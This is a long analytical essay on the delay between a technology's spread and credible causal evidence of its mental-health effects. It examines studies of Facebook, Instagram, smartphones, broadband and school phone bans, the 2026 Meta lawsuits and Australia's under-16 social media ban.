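For comparison, if every adult had always smoked a pack a day, no survey would find a link between smoking and lung cancer, because everyone would smoke the same amount. Researchers would attribute differences in who got the disease to genes or air pollution. They would be right about those differences but would miss the main cause of the disease.

Because products take time to spread, researchers could have spent ChatGPT's first three years measuring the mood of people who had not yet tried it. A team funded in the fourth year can still recruit users, but it can learn how they felt before they started only by asking them to remember.

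### Data, money and publication

In the study by Allcott and colleagues, collecting the data took much less time than publishing the results. Meta began inviting Facebook and Instagram users to participate on August 31, 2020, and the final survey closed eleven weeks later, on November 18. The paper on mood appeared in April 2025. ChatGPT launched two years after the survey closed and had about 500 million weekly users by the time the paper appeared.

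Part of the delay was specific to this study, which was mainly about the election. The team first planned a single paper, then split the results and published the political ones in 2024. Another study might be faster, but even the 2025 version was a working paper that had not yet been through journal review.

The study also needed money and access to the platforms. Meta put invitations at the top of the feeds of 10.6 million Facebook users, fewer than 20,000 of whom ended up in the main analysis. Paying participants on both platforms would have cost almost $3 million if everyone had complied. Seven earlier experiments, done without internal platform data, had at most 1,955 participants each. The University of Cambridge summary of Orben and Matias's paper also attributes the slow arrival of good causal evidence to a lack of data and funding.

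Better planning could remove most of this delay, because none of it depends on how fast a harm develops. Before launch, a company and outside researchers could agree on data access, set aside the money and write the code for the analysis. They could then publish the main result within weeks of the final survey. Peer review would still take time, but it could follow publication.

Survey studies can appear years before experiments, but they are not always a good substitute. When Allcott and colleagues analyzed their data with standard survey methods, as if they had not run an experiment, the estimates were wrong in unpredictable directions. Some indicated a benefit where the experiment found a harm, or the reverse. A larger sample does not fix this problem.

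### Models that change before the results appear

For a chatbot, even a short delay can mean that the results describe a model few people still use. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) gives the example of an Oxford study which found that AI often gave wrong health advice, mostly because of how users asked their questions. The participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. By the time the article appeared in February 2026, OpenAI had upgraded ChatGPT to GPT-5.2. The study can't show whether the newer model gives better advice or whether users still ask questions in ways that mislead it.

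Faster publication would help with results like these, where a single conversation is enough to reveal the problem, but not with harms that take longer to develop than a model stays in use. If a company replaces its model every six months and a harm takes a year of use to develop, no one will use any single model long enough to be harmed by it alone. Researchers then cannot measure that model's long-term effect, however much funding they have.

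Researchers can still measure the effect of using the service for a year while its models change. That estimate may be more useful to a parent or a health ministry, since it reflects what users experience. A company that wants to know what to fix needs to study particular features, such as a chatbot's memory of past conversations or its tendency to flatter. Researchers can test these with a model whose weights anyone can download, such as Llama 3, because nobody can withdraw it halfway through a study, but participants would be using an older and probably weaker model than the one on their phones.

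Old results can also remain informative after a product changes. When Facebook reached colleges in 2004 and 2005, it had no news feed and less than a hundredth of its later users. Yet Braghieri and colleagues estimated an effect for that early version that, given the margins of error, could be the same size as the one Allcott and colleagues found for the much-changed Facebook of 2020. This may be a coincidence, but it is a reason not to dismiss every result about an old version.

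### Waiting for experts to agree

Small studies can prolong disagreement. In the seven earlier experiments that Allcott and colleagues found, the estimated benefit of leaving social media ranged from 0.02 SD in a study of 151 people to 0.47 SD in a study of 140. With 70 people per group, an estimate has to exceed about 0.33 SD to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.06 SD, any significant estimate of harm from such a study will be more than five times too large, and most such studies will find nothing significant. Experts can then disagree by citing either the several large effects or the majority of studies that found none, though all of the results are compatible with the same small effect.

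Selective publication makes this worse. Naqvi and colleagues warn that when most studies in a field are small, the published significant results systematically overstate the effect. Averaging them does not remove the error, because the studies that would balance it may never have been published. The seven earlier experiments averaged 0.11 SD when weighted by precision, almost twice the estimate from the much larger Facebook study.

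Larger trials with published plans would remove some of this disagreement. Mansfield and colleagues urge researchers to correct the recurring flaws of social media research before the expected wave of studies on AI and young people. Agreeing beforehand on the outcomes and the smallest effect that matters would also help, because experts could no longer choose a threshold after seeing which side it favored. But two experts who accept the same estimate of 0.06 SD may still disagree about whether it justifies restricting a product that many people find useful, and more data on mood will not resolve that disagreement.

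## Social media: eighteen years from launch to a strong causal estimate

For most of Facebook's first sixteen years, nearly all the evidence on social media and mental health was correlational. The National Academies' *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2024) cites a review of more than 200 papers published between 2006 and 2018, which found that people who used social media more were slightly more anxious and depressed, but also slightly better connected to other people. Other reviews found weak associations or no strong ones. Most of the studies surveyed each person only once, so they could not show whether heavy use came before low mood or after it.

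Following people over time does not fully solve this problem. The committee gives the example of a teenager who learns that their parents are divorcing and immediately turns to social media for distraction. If the distress takes months to develop, researchers will see heavy use first and poor mental health later, even though the divorce caused both. Almost all teenagers also already used social media, so researchers could find few to study before they started.

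Randomised trials began to appear in 2016. The earliest of the seven that Allcott and colleagues found is Tromholt's *The Facebook Experiment*, with 888 participants. With two equal groups, a trial of that size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.19 SD or more, three times the effect that Allcott and colleagues later estimated for Facebook. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), by Allcott, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and Gentzkow, had a main sample almost twice as large. It consisted of people who used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day and would give it up for a month for $102. Allcott and colleagues showed advertisements to 1.9 million Facebook users to find 2,897 people to randomise.

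The detection lag for social media depends on the question. In September 2005, about 85 percent of students at US colleges with access to Facebook had a profile. The first rough answer on whether people feel better after a short time off Facebook came 11 years after that date, and a better one came after about 15 years. An estimate of Facebook's effect on the mental health of a whole community took 17 years.

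### A natural experiment at 775 colleges

In Facebook's first years, students could join only with an email address from a college where it had opened, and most joined quickly. By September 2005, the first 100 colleges had 86 accounts for every 100 undergraduates, and in early 2006 about three quarters of users logged in at least once a day. The date Facebook opened at a college is therefore a good guide to when students there began using it.

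Braghieri and colleagues collected these dates for 775 colleges and combined them with more than 430,000 responses to the National College Health Assessment, a twice-yearly survey of students. The responses came from seventeen waves, from spring 2000 to spring 2008. None of the questions were about social media, so the researchers could not tell which students had an account. But comparing whole colleges rules out reverse causation, because depressed students did not decide when Facebook opened at their college.

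Economists call the method difference-in-differences. Suppose College A gets Facebook in autumn 2004 and College B gets it in autumn 2005. Suppose also that the share of distressed students would rise by one percentage point a year at both colleges without Facebook, and that Facebook adds one point by the first spring after it arrives and another by the second.

| Share of students in distress | Spring 2004 | Spring 2005 | Spring 2006 |
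|---|---|---|---|
| College A (Facebook from autumn 2004) | 28% | 30% | 32% |
| College B (Facebook from autumn 2005) | 24% | 25% | 27% |

Between spring 2004 and spring 2005, distress rises by two points at College A and by one point at College B. The one-point difference is the correct estimate of Facebook's effect in its first year, even though College A had more distressed students to begin with and distress was rising everywhere.

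A year later, the same calculation wrongly gives an estimate of zero, because distress rises by two points both at College B, which has just received Facebook, and at College A, where Facebook's effect is still growing. A standard regression averages both comparisons, so it understates an effect that builds up over time. In 2020 and 2021, econometricians proposed methods that leave out comparisons with places that already have the product. Braghieri and colleagues tried four of these methods, and all four showed the effect growing over the first semesters after Facebook arrived, whereas the standard regression showed a fairly flat line.

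Their main result, from the standard regression with about 360,000 students, is a worsening of 0.085 SD in an index of poor mental health. The simplest version of that regression gives 0.137 SD. The researchers prefer the version that gives 0.085 SD, which compares each college with itself at other times, because colleges could join or leave the survey between waves. The estimate falls to 0.077 SD if they also allow separate linear trends for groups of colleges that got Facebook in different semesters.

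The better-known result, a two-percentage-point increase in depression from a base of 25 percent, is less direct. The health survey did not include a standard depression questionnaire, so Braghieri and colleagues gave both sets of questions to more than 500 other students and used their answers to predict which students in the original survey would have counted as depressed. The correlation between their index and the questionnaire score was 0.66, which is high enough for a rough conversion, but the two-point increase is based on predicted cases rather than a count of patients.

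Depression and anxiety worsened most, while the estimates for anorexia and bulimia were close to zero. The share of students who said that depression, anxiety or seasonal affective disorder had hurt their academic work rose three percentage points, from 13 percent. The researchers also used traits such as age and sex to predict students' susceptibility to mental illness. The use of therapy, antidepressants and other depression services rose about four times as much in the most susceptible fifth of students as in the least susceptible.

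### Could something else explain the result?

The method assumes that, without Facebook, mental health would have changed by the same amount at early and late colleges. There is some reason to doubt this, because colleges that got Facebook early were larger, more selective and more often on the East Coast, and their students had worse mental health to begin with. But Braghieri and colleagues found no sign that mental health was changing differently at the two groups of colleges in the semesters before Facebook arrived.

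They also made a comparison that does not need this assumption. In early spring 2006, a first-year student at Harvard had been able to use Facebook for one full semester at college, and a final-year student for more than three. Students with longer access reported worse mental health than others at the same college in the same survey wave. The researchers estimated that five semesters of access raised the probability of a depression diagnosis by about 32 percent. This comparison would mislead if the usual gap in mental health between older and younger students had changed in those years for another reason.

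Facebook may instead have made students more willing to admit to problems they already had. In that case, fewer students should have left the sensitive questions blank, but the share of missing answers did not change. Reports of eating disorders, which also carry a stigma, did not increase either.

Braghieri and colleagues note that their data cannot show the effects of features Facebook added later, or whether users learn over the years to protect themselves. They also note that the symptoms are self-reported and that the students may differ from younger teenagers and older adults. Another concern is that, on average, only 37 percent of invited students took the survey. The researchers found no meaningful change in respondents' age, sex or other recorded traits after Facebook arrived, which makes it less likely that a change in who responded produced the result.

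### Fourteen years between the data and the paper

The last wave of survey data dates from spring 2008, and the paper appeared in November 2022. Most of the usual causes of delay cannot explain those fourteen years, because any harm had already developed and the students had already answered the survey questions.

The dates when Facebook arrived at each college were public, but finding them took some work. Facebook's front page listed the colleges it had most recently opened to, and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old websites, saved a copy every day or two for most of the relevant period. Researchers had published dates for the first 100 colleges by 2015. The American College Health Association, which owned the survey, had promised colleges privacy, so it added the Facebook dates to the survey data itself and then removed anything that could identify a college.

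The newer statistical methods made the result more convincing, but Braghieri and colleagues got the 0.085 estimate from a standard regression that economists already used widely in 2008. Peer review also explains little of the gap. Judging by its manuscript number, the paper reached the journal in 2021, so review and publication took less than two years.

That leaves about twelve years in which, as far as the published record shows, nobody combined the two datasets. One likely reason is that the question did not yet seem urgent. The steep rise in depression among young Americans happened mostly after 2008, and Braghieri and colleagues cite work from 2017 and 2019 as the source of the theory that social media contributed to it. The idea for the method came from Armona, an economist who in 2019 used Facebook's staggered arrival to study students' later earnings. He then helped Braghieri and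 colleagues assemble the arrival dates.

If someone had done the same analysis in 2009, the lag among US college students would have been about four years instead of 17. At the time, nobody could know which of many new products would become a public concern, but the analysis would have taken a few researchers perhaps a year or two. Facebook had the exact date it launched at each college and the number of users there, but nobody at the company or in government had the job of checking for harm.

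### Six weeks without Facebook or Instagram

Allcott and colleagues studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a randomly chosen 27 percent $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the 2020 US election, and offered the others $25 to stay off for the first week only. Both groups therefore knew they were in a study about leaving social media, so this knowledge was less likely to explain a difference between them. Because the second group was also paid to stay off for the first week, the experiment measures the effect of five extra weeks away.

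Most participants stayed off the platform as agreed. On a typical day in those five weeks, 15 to 20 percent of the six-week group used it, compared with about 90 percent of the control group. The researchers adjusted their estimates to reflect the effect of staying off it completely.

Just after the election, participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed and anxious. An index of the three answers was 0.060 SD better among people who had left Facebook (95 percent confidence interval about 0.03 to 0.09) and 0.041 SD better among those who had left Instagram (about 0.01 to 0.07). An improvement of 0.060 SD would move a person from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. Averaged over both platforms and all three questions, the effect is about the same as if 4 people in 100 had improved their answer by one step, for example from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often".

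Only the Facebook result met the standard for significance that the researchers had set in advance. Their published plan covered 61 main outcomes, most of them political. With 61 tests, about three would look significant at the usual 5 percent level even if leaving the platforms had no effect on anything, so the plan required an adjustment for the number of tests. The adjusted p-value for Facebook was 0.002, below the threshold of 0.05. For Instagram, the adjustment raised the p-value from 0.016 to 0.139.

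Someone who cares only about mood could reasonably use the unadjusted figure, as Allcott and colleagues acknowledge. The number of questions about politics in the same study doesn't affect whether Instagram makes people unhappy. But a plan is meant to prevent researchers from choosing the more favorable test afterwards, so the Instagram result is best treated as probable, not established.

The same caution applies to the most discussed result, an improvement of 0.111 SD among women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram. Allcott and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and the differences among the four age and sex groups they compared fell just short of significance. The result fits public worries about Instagram and young women, and chance alone would rarely produce an estimate that large in a group chosen beforehand. On Facebook, by contrast, the effect was larger in people over 35.

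In the 2020 experiment, leaving Facebook helped people more if their mood was poor at the start. But the later study, with about ten times as many Facebook users, found no significant difference in the effect between people who started with better and worse moods.

### Why the two studies answer different questions

Both studies concern Facebook and mood, and their estimates are close. But Braghieri and colleagues estimated the effect of Facebook's arrival in a whole community, while Allcott and colleagues estimated the effect of one person leaving when almost everyone else stayed.

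| | Braghieri and colleagues | Allcott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | Facebook opened at a college | A person stayed off for five extra weeks |
| Participants | US undergraduates | US adults who accepted payment to leave |
| What people had instead | Few similar services | Many other apps |
| Longest exposure or absence | About two and a half years | Six weeks |
| Estimate | 0.085 SD worse with Facebook | 0.060 SD better without Facebook, 0.041 SD better without Instagram |
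| End of data collection | Spring 2008 | November 2020 |
| Publication | November 2022 | April 2025 |

The effect of leaving a platform depends heavily on what people do instead. Allcott and colleagues tracked phone use for about a quarter of their participants. People who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it, but their total time on apps fell by only 9 minutes. People who left Instagram moved all the time they saved to other apps. The experiment therefore mostly compares Facebook or Instagram with substitutes such as TikTok, YouTube and web browsing. If those substitutes are about as bad for mood, leaving Facebook or Instagram would do little good even if social media as a whole did considerable harm. When Facebook reached colleges in 2004, students had few close substitutes, so studying its arrival comes closer to comparing social media with no social media.

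An adult deciding whether to quit Facebook for a month can learn more from Allcott and colleagues, because that adult's friends will stay on the platform, as the participants' friends did. A government considering a ban for everyone under 16 needs an estimate for a whole community, like the one by Braghieri and colleagues, but for younger people and today's platforms. Neither study provides one. Experiments that pay people to leave also can't easily detect the lasting effects of years of use. This problem also matters for holdout groups.

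The two teams overlap. Braghieri wrote the 2020 deactivation study with Allcott and Gentzkow, who led the 2025 study. Levy was an unpaid member of the research project with Meta that produced the 2025 study. The agreement between the results is still informative because the data and designs are separate, but it would be stronger evidence if the researchers were unconnected.

### The case that the effects are small

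The National Academies committee reviewed research published mainly between January 2018 and May 2023 and concluded that it does not show that social media changes teenagers' health across the population. The committee also judged broad restrictions on teenagers' access neither practical nor desirable. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Science doesn't yet support broad restrictions on teens' access to social media* (2023), the committee's members called for more research on the causal effects of specific features and asked companies to share their data with researchers.

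This conclusion is compatible with the two strongest studies because neither covers the committee's main age group. Allcott and colleagues recruited only adults, and Braghieri and colleagues studied undergraduates. For 14-year-olds, the committee had to rely largely on correlations, which it described as small and based mainly on one-time surveys. In its National Academies report, the committee also warned that a small average correlation may conceal a mix of good and bad experiences. Among LGBTQ+ teenagers, for example, social media use is associated with fewer depressive symptoms but more bullying.

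Newer evidence makes a large average effect on adults less likely. The biggest experiment found a smaller effect than the earlier ones did on average. Allcott and colleagues also compare their results with 419 trials of psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioral therapy and mindfulness, which improved well-being by 0.27 SD on average, about five times as much as leaving Facebook did. In a 2025 review of research on young people, Mansfield and colleagues likewise leaned toward the view that any population-level effect is small.

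Neither study suggests that social media explains most of the decline in young people's mental health. Between 2008 and 2022, a measure of distress among Americans aged 18 to 24 worsened by 0.37 standard deviations. The effect of leaving Instagram on people of that age was about 17 percent as large, though Allcott and colleagues warn that this is not an estimate of Instagram's share of the decline. Braghieri and colleagues attempted such an estimate for Facebook. Its arrival raised the share of students who had been severely depressed in the past year by about 3 percentage points. That share rose by about 12 points between 2000 and 2019, so Facebook would account for roughly a quarter of the increase.

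That calculation assumes that Facebook use and its effects stayed the same after 2005 and that the effects did not accumulate. Braghieri and colleagues found that students with more semesters of access were worse off, which casts doubt on the last assumption. A quarter would be too low if the effects kept accumulating, and too high if students learned to cope with Facebook or if its later features were less harmful. The decline also has other proposed causes, and the dispute over teenage trends is largely about the smartphone, which arrived in the same years.

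The evidence is more consistent with a small average harm to adults than with no effect. Both studies found harm using different designs, and each study's 95 percent confidence interval for Facebook excludes zero. The size and direction of the average effect on younger teenagers remain uncertain.

### The Los Angeles verdict

Scientists still lacked a strong estimate of social media's average effect on children when, on March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for the depression and anxiety of a 20-year-old identified as Kaley. She said she had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that half of the award was compensation and half was punitive damages, and that Meta was responsible for 70 percent of it.

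Her lawyers showed the jury internal Meta documents about attracting children and argued that features such as infinite scroll and autoplay were addictive by design. The companies pointed to medical records that indicated abuse at home and noted that her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor. They also insisted throughout the case that there was no scientific proof that social media causes mental health problems. By 2026 that was an overstatement, although neither of the two best studies covers children or YouTube.

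In early June, the judge refused to set aside the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed notice of an appeal in July, and YouTube planned to do the same, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). A second Los Angeles case, involving two teenagers, reached jury selection in late October. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that Meta, TikTok and YouTube had settled with both by October 30. Snapchat's parent company, the only remaining defendant, settled the following Monday, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*, so the jury never heard the case. Other plaintiffs chosen for early trials had already settled or dropped their claims.

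The largest agreement came in August 2026, when Meta settled with 48 states for up to $18 billion over ten years, subject to court approval. It also agreed to changes such as default time limits for teenagers and disabling "like" counts (Ortutay, Chan and Huamani, *META REACHES $18B SETTLEMENT WITH STATES*). Florida and New Mexico are not part of the agreement. If Meta makes the changes only in the 48 states that settled, teenagers in the other two would form a comparison group, and researchers could use difference-in-differences again. However, Meta may well prefer to run one version nationwide, and two states make a weak comparison group because a local event in either could distort the result.

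Estimates of average mood have little bearing on the two decisions in New Mexico's case against Meta. In March 2026, a jury ordered the company to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms and failing to protect young users from predators. In October, a judge added a $25 billion penalty after a jury found that Meta had misled Facebook users about privacy and its handling of hate speech. Meta has said it will appeal.

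In Kaley's case, the jury had to decide whether her compulsive use of social media was a "substantial factor" in her problems. It did not have to find that social media was the only or main cause, or consider the platforms' effects on anyone else. A population estimate alone could not have answered the jury's question. Suppose a product raises the share of users with depression from 25 to 27 percent and never prevents a case. Two of every 27 depressed users would then not be depressed without the product, so the probability that it made the difference for a randomly chosen depressed user is 2/27, or about 7 percent. In general, this probability is (R − 1)/R, where R is the risk with the product divided by the risk without it, so it exceeds one half only if the product more than doubles the risk.

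Evidence about a particular person can greatly raise or lower that probability. Kaley testified that she ran to the school bathroom to check her "likes", and the jury also heard that she had suffered abuse at home. The jury weighed both pieces of evidence, which distinguished her from a user picked at random.

The 7 percent could also be too low if the product helps some people. If it causes depression in five users out of 100 and prevents it in three others, the rate still rises from 25 to 27 percent, but the product caused the depression of five of the 27 depressed users, or 19 percent. Many people could then have a valid claim against a company even if its product has almost no effect on the average rate of depression.

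For the same reason, verdicts cannot be used to estimate social media's effect on a population. The plaintiffs are people who believe that social media harmed them, and lawyers on both sides influence which cases reach a jury. Even if juries found against the companies in all of the roughly 2,000 related lawsuits, the verdicts would not show whether depression among teenagers had risen by two points, stayed the same or fallen, because people whom social media helped have no reason to sue.

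## Smartphones: when almost no comparison group is left

Smartphones are harder to study than Facebook because "using a phone" covers many activities. In one evening, a teenager might message a friend, follow a map home, watch two hours of videos and lie awake reading about a war. Some of these may improve her mood and others may worsen it, so the phone's overall effect depends on the mix of activities, which differs from person to person and changes as new apps appear.

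Researchers also have few people left to compare phone owners with. Most children in England own a smartphone by age 11, according to *School phone policies and their association with mental wellbeing* (Goodyear, Randhawa and colleagues, 2025). Those without one may have less money or stricter parents, and either could affect their mood. Researchers can compare heavy users with light users instead, but most have had to rely on people's estimates of their own phone use. A former college counselor writing in Flux argues that these estimates are inaccurate, especially those of distressed people. In the counselor's research, the link between use and distress was weaker when software recorded the use.

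### The argument from timing

The psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt base part of their case on timing. They argue that the mental health of American teenagers began to worsen around 2012, just as smartphones became common, and worsened most among girls. *The Case Against Social Media* (2026), a post in Haidt's newsletter After Babel, describes people born between about 1996 and 2011 as the first to go through puberty with social media in their pockets.

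Survey data fit this account. *The consequences of abuse, neglect and cyber-bullying* (Blanchflower and Bryson, 2025) reports that distress has risen sharply among American women under 25 since about 2011, but only a little among men of that age. Worldwide smartphone sales rose from about 300 million in 2010 to 1.2 billion in 2014.

The suicide rates they cite fit less well. Among American women aged 15 to 24, the rate rose from 3.1 per 100,000 in 2007 to 4.0 in 2011 and 5.8 in 2017. That is about 6.5 percent a year both before and after 2011, so the rise did not speed up when smartphones became common. It did speed up among young men, from about 3 percent a year to about 4 percent, but according to the timing argument, the bigger change should have been among women. Suicide is rare and has many causes, so these figures do not rule out an effect on ordinary distress.

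### What the critics say

The psychologist Candice Odgers replied to Haidt in a 2024 essay in *Nature*. She argued that researchers had spent years looking for large effects and found small, mixed or no associations. She also argued that teenagers who already have mental health problems may use social media more, or use it differently.

In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analyzed surveys of more than 350,000 teenagers and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, so a teenager whose use is one standard deviation above average would be expected to score 0.06 standard deviations below average on well-being. As with the similar estimate for Facebook, a shift that small could still add many cases of depression across a population. So the small size of the association is a weaker objection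 than the uncertainty about its cause.

After Babel objects that such averages mix social media with other technologies and girls with boys. It cites a study of 10,904 British 14-year-olds in which depression was about twice as common among those who used social media for at least five hours a day as among those who used it for under an hour. Separating the groups makes the association larger but does not show whether heavy use causes depression or depression causes heavy use.

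Critics also point out that countries differ. Przybylski and Matti Vuorre compared well-being in 72 countries as Facebook spread and found no consistent sign of harm. On the other side, *The declining mental health of the young* reports that young people are now worse off than older people in 44 countries. The data for 42 of those countries begin in 2020, when smartphones were already widespread, so they cannot show whether the problem began with the phones.

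Another objection is that diagnoses can rise because doctors screen more patients or people talk more openly about their problems. This probably explains part of the rise in some records. But Blanchflower and Bryson cite researchers who doubt that openness explains the American trend, because suicides rose too.

The rise also followed a deep recession. Unemployment among Americans aged 16 to 24 peaked at 18.4 percent in July 2010 and stayed above 10 percent until 2017. Mental health also worsened among students too young to be looking for work, which suggests that unemployment was not the whole explanation, though many of their parents may have lost jobs. Blanchflower and Bryson found that more young people were also reporting a difficult childhood, including living with a depressed parent. Smartphones spread through rich countries within a few years of each other, so timing alone cannot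 separate their effect from the effects of other changes in those years.

### Broadband as a stand-in for phones

Fast internet reached some places years before others, so researchers can compare places much as Braghieri and colleagues compared colleges. In *Lost in the net?*, Donati, Durante and colleagues (2025) studied the spread of broadband in Italy and found that it raised the prevalence of mental disorders by 0.08 SD among people born between 1985 and 1995 but had no effect on those born between 1974 and 1984. The harm fell mainly on people who got broadband before they turned 20.

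The older group makes the result more convincing, because if a region that got broadband early had also opened new psychiatric clinics, diagnoses should have risen in both age groups. Young people might still have become more willing to seek help, but Donati and colleagues found similar increases in self-harm and in urgent or compulsory hospital admissions, which depend less on that willingness. The similarity between the 0.08 SD estimate and the 0.085 SD estimate for Facebook means little, because the first measures how common disorders are and the second measures questionnaire scores.

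The Italian data cover 2001 to 2013, and for most of those years few people had smartphones. If broadband on a family computer was enough to harm young people, the problem began before the smartphone. That supports Haidt's broader concern about life online but weakens the claim that smartphones were the turning point. As with Facebook, there was a long delay before the results appeared. The data ended in 2013, but Donati and colleagues released the first version of their study in April 2022.

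A Spanish study comes closer to the ages and years in dispute. *High speed internet and the widening gender gap in adolescent mental health* (Arenas-Arroyo, Fernández-Kranz and Nollenberger, 2022) compared provinces as they got fiber-optic connections between 2007 and 2019. Faster internet led to more hospital diagnoses of mental and behavioral problems among teenage girls, but not among boys. It also increased adolescent suicide, especially among girls. Girls spent less time sleeping, doing homework and seeing family and friends. The study found no evidence that online bullying increased.

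These results reflect everything a fast connection makes possible. In an article on VoxEU, the Spanish researchers list Netflix and HBO alongside Instagram and TikTok among the services that grew with fiber. A girl who stays up until two watching a series on television would count towards the effect. Hospital records also include only severe cases, so they are a poor measure of ordinary low mood.

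*The declining mental health of the young* cites studies from Germany and the UK that also found harm where broadband spread, particularly to young women, and concludes that the evidence from all these countries "seems to settle the matter" of whether smartphones are a cause. The studies are good evidence that fast internet harmed some young people, but they don't settle whether smartphones did, because a teenager in a town without fiber could still have a smartphone, and one with fiber might browse mostly on a laptop. Comparing places as they got mobile internet would test the effect of phones more directly, if the places that got it first were not already changing in other ways.

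### Two weeks without mobile internet

In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) asked 467 iPhone users in the US and Canada, average age 32, to install an app that blocked all internet access on their phones for two weeks. Participants could still call, text and go online on a computer. A randomly chosen half started immediately, and the other half served as a control group for two weeks before starting their own block.

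In the group that started immediately, average phone use fell from 314 minutes a day to 161. Mental health improved by about 0.4 SD relative to the control group, judging by the published averages. That improvement is more than six times the one Allcott and colleagues found for leaving Facebook, and about as large as the decline caused by losing a job. The control group improved by a similar amount when it started later.

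(Castelo and colleagues report the improvement as 0.57, but they divide by the spread of the changes, not by the spread of scores between people. They also note that the effect on depression was larger than that of antidepressants. Antidepressant trials usually compare the drug with a placebo, which removes the effect of expecting to feel better, and this trial had no placebo.)

Participants' expectations are a serious concern, because they knew that the study was about smartphones and well-being, and 83 percent were fairly or very motivated to use their phones less. Only 119 of the 467 participants kept the block on for at least 10 of the 14 days. On the paper's measure, mental health improved by 0.68 among these 119 and by 0.56 among all 313 who completed the study. The other 194 must therefore have improved by roughly 0.5, or almost three quarters as much, although about 60 of them never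 set up the block. Castelo and colleagues suggest that cutting down may be enough to help. But people who hoped to feel better could also have reported feeling better whether or not they used their phones less.

Performance on a computer test of attention also improved, though by less than half as much as mental health, and expectations are less likely to explain that result. The trial is good evidence that motivated adults can benefit from a break from mobile internet, but the 0.4 SD probably overstates the effect on a typical phone owner. The trial also cannot show what happens to a 13-year-old over five years, or what would happen if all her friends gave up mobile internet too.

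### School rules that barely changed phone use

By the time researchers had good evidence on school phone rules, about a quarter of countries had banned phones in public schools. Weiss and Bonell (2025), in *Smartphone use and mental health*, note that governments were acting with little causal evidence that less time on social media improves mental health. Goodyear and colleagues searched for peer-reviewed studies of how school phone policies affect mental health and found none, so they compared 20 English schools that banned recreational phone use with 10 that allowed it.

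The 1,227 pupils, aged 12 to 15, had similar well-being in both kinds of school. On a scale from 14 to 70, pupils at strict schools scored 0.48 points lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.05 points lower to 1.06 points higher (−0.23 to +0.12 SD). The researchers had planned the study to detect a difference of 3 points, and the interval excludes a difference that large. But strict rules could still have a benefit of 0.12 SD, twice the 0.06 SD effect of leaving Facebook.

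This is weak evidence about phones because pupils at strict schools spent 40 minutes less on them during school hours but almost the same total time over the whole weekday. Even if they had not made up that time outside school, 40 minutes might be too little to matter. In the same data, each extra hour of weekday phone use was associated with a well-being score about half a point lower. If that association were entirely causal, 40 minutes less would raise the score by about 0.36 points, or 0.04 SD, which a study of 30 schools could not detect.

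The study also compared the schools only after they had adopted their rules. A school might introduce a ban because many of its pupils are unhappy, and that would hide any benefit of the ban. Goodyear and colleagues adjusted for differences such as school size and local deprivation, but only about a tenth of the schools they approached took part. Of the 20 strict schools, 16 let pupils keep their phones in their bags, so the results provide little evidence about locked pouches or lockers.

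Even this relatively simple comparison took almost three years. The study's protocol, *Smartphones, social Media and Adolescent mental well-being*, gave a planned start date of April 2022, and the main results appeared in February 2025.

### Australia's ban for under-16s

On December 10, 2025, Australia began requiring platforms such as TikTok, Instagram and YouTube to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. Children can still have phones and watch some platforms without logging in. Before the ban, the online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed 4,121 children and their parents, so researchers know how the children felt at that point. Researchers could not plan a similar survey for the arrival of the smartphone, because it had no set date.

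eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares the answers of 803 children aged 10 to 15 before the ban and about three months after it. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4 to 42.1 percent, but the share who had used one in the past four weeks fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 percent. Half of the children who still had accounts said the platform had not asked them to confirm their age. Well-being, distress, self-esteem and sleep quality did not change.

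These early results provide almost no evidence about whether social media harms children. Suppose giving up the restricted platforms improves a child's mood by 0.4 SD, as in the phone trial. If 4.4 percent of children give them up, average mood improves by less than 0.02 SD. The smallest change in average scores that eSafety reported as significant was 0.09 SD, about five times that. The survey would very probably have found no change in well-being even if social media were doing great harm.

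The ban did change what children thought others were doing. The share who said most children their age use social media fell from 85.1 to 74.0 percent, and the share who thought children without it are missing out fell from 43.3 to 36.3 percent. A trial in which individuals quit cannot produce this benefit, because their friends stay online. But news coverage of the ban may have changed these beliefs more than the ban itself did. The ban may also have had a downside, since the share of parents who did not know their child was using social media rose from 23.3 to 33.3 percent.

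The law applied everywhere at once, so eSafety has no comparison group of Australian under-16s who were not subject to it. Children did more homework after the ban, but this may partly reflect the time of year, because the first survey took place around the end of the school year. The 12-month survey, scheduled for November and December 2026, should avoid this problem because it falls in the same season as the first.

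Older teenagers offer a rough comparison. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) describes a University of Newcastle study of 408 Australians aged 12 to 17. Daily social media use rose among participants over 16, fell slightly at ages 14 and 15, and stayed the same at ages 12 and 13. If use would otherwise have risen at every age, the ban had more effect than a before-and-after comparison suggests. However, older teenagers may increase their use for reasons that do not apply to a 12-year-old, and the ban may also affect them through friends who are under 16.

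Other countries may provide better comparisons. Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye have moved towards similar laws. If the laws take effect in different years and platforms enforce them, researchers could compare whole countries using difference-in-differences.

### A lag of ten years or thirteen

The detection lag for smartphones depends on what counts as a credible estimate. About 40 percent of US adults had a smartphone by 2012. If fast home internet can stand in for phones, the natural experiments in Italy and Spain provided credible estimates by 2022, so the lag was about ten years.

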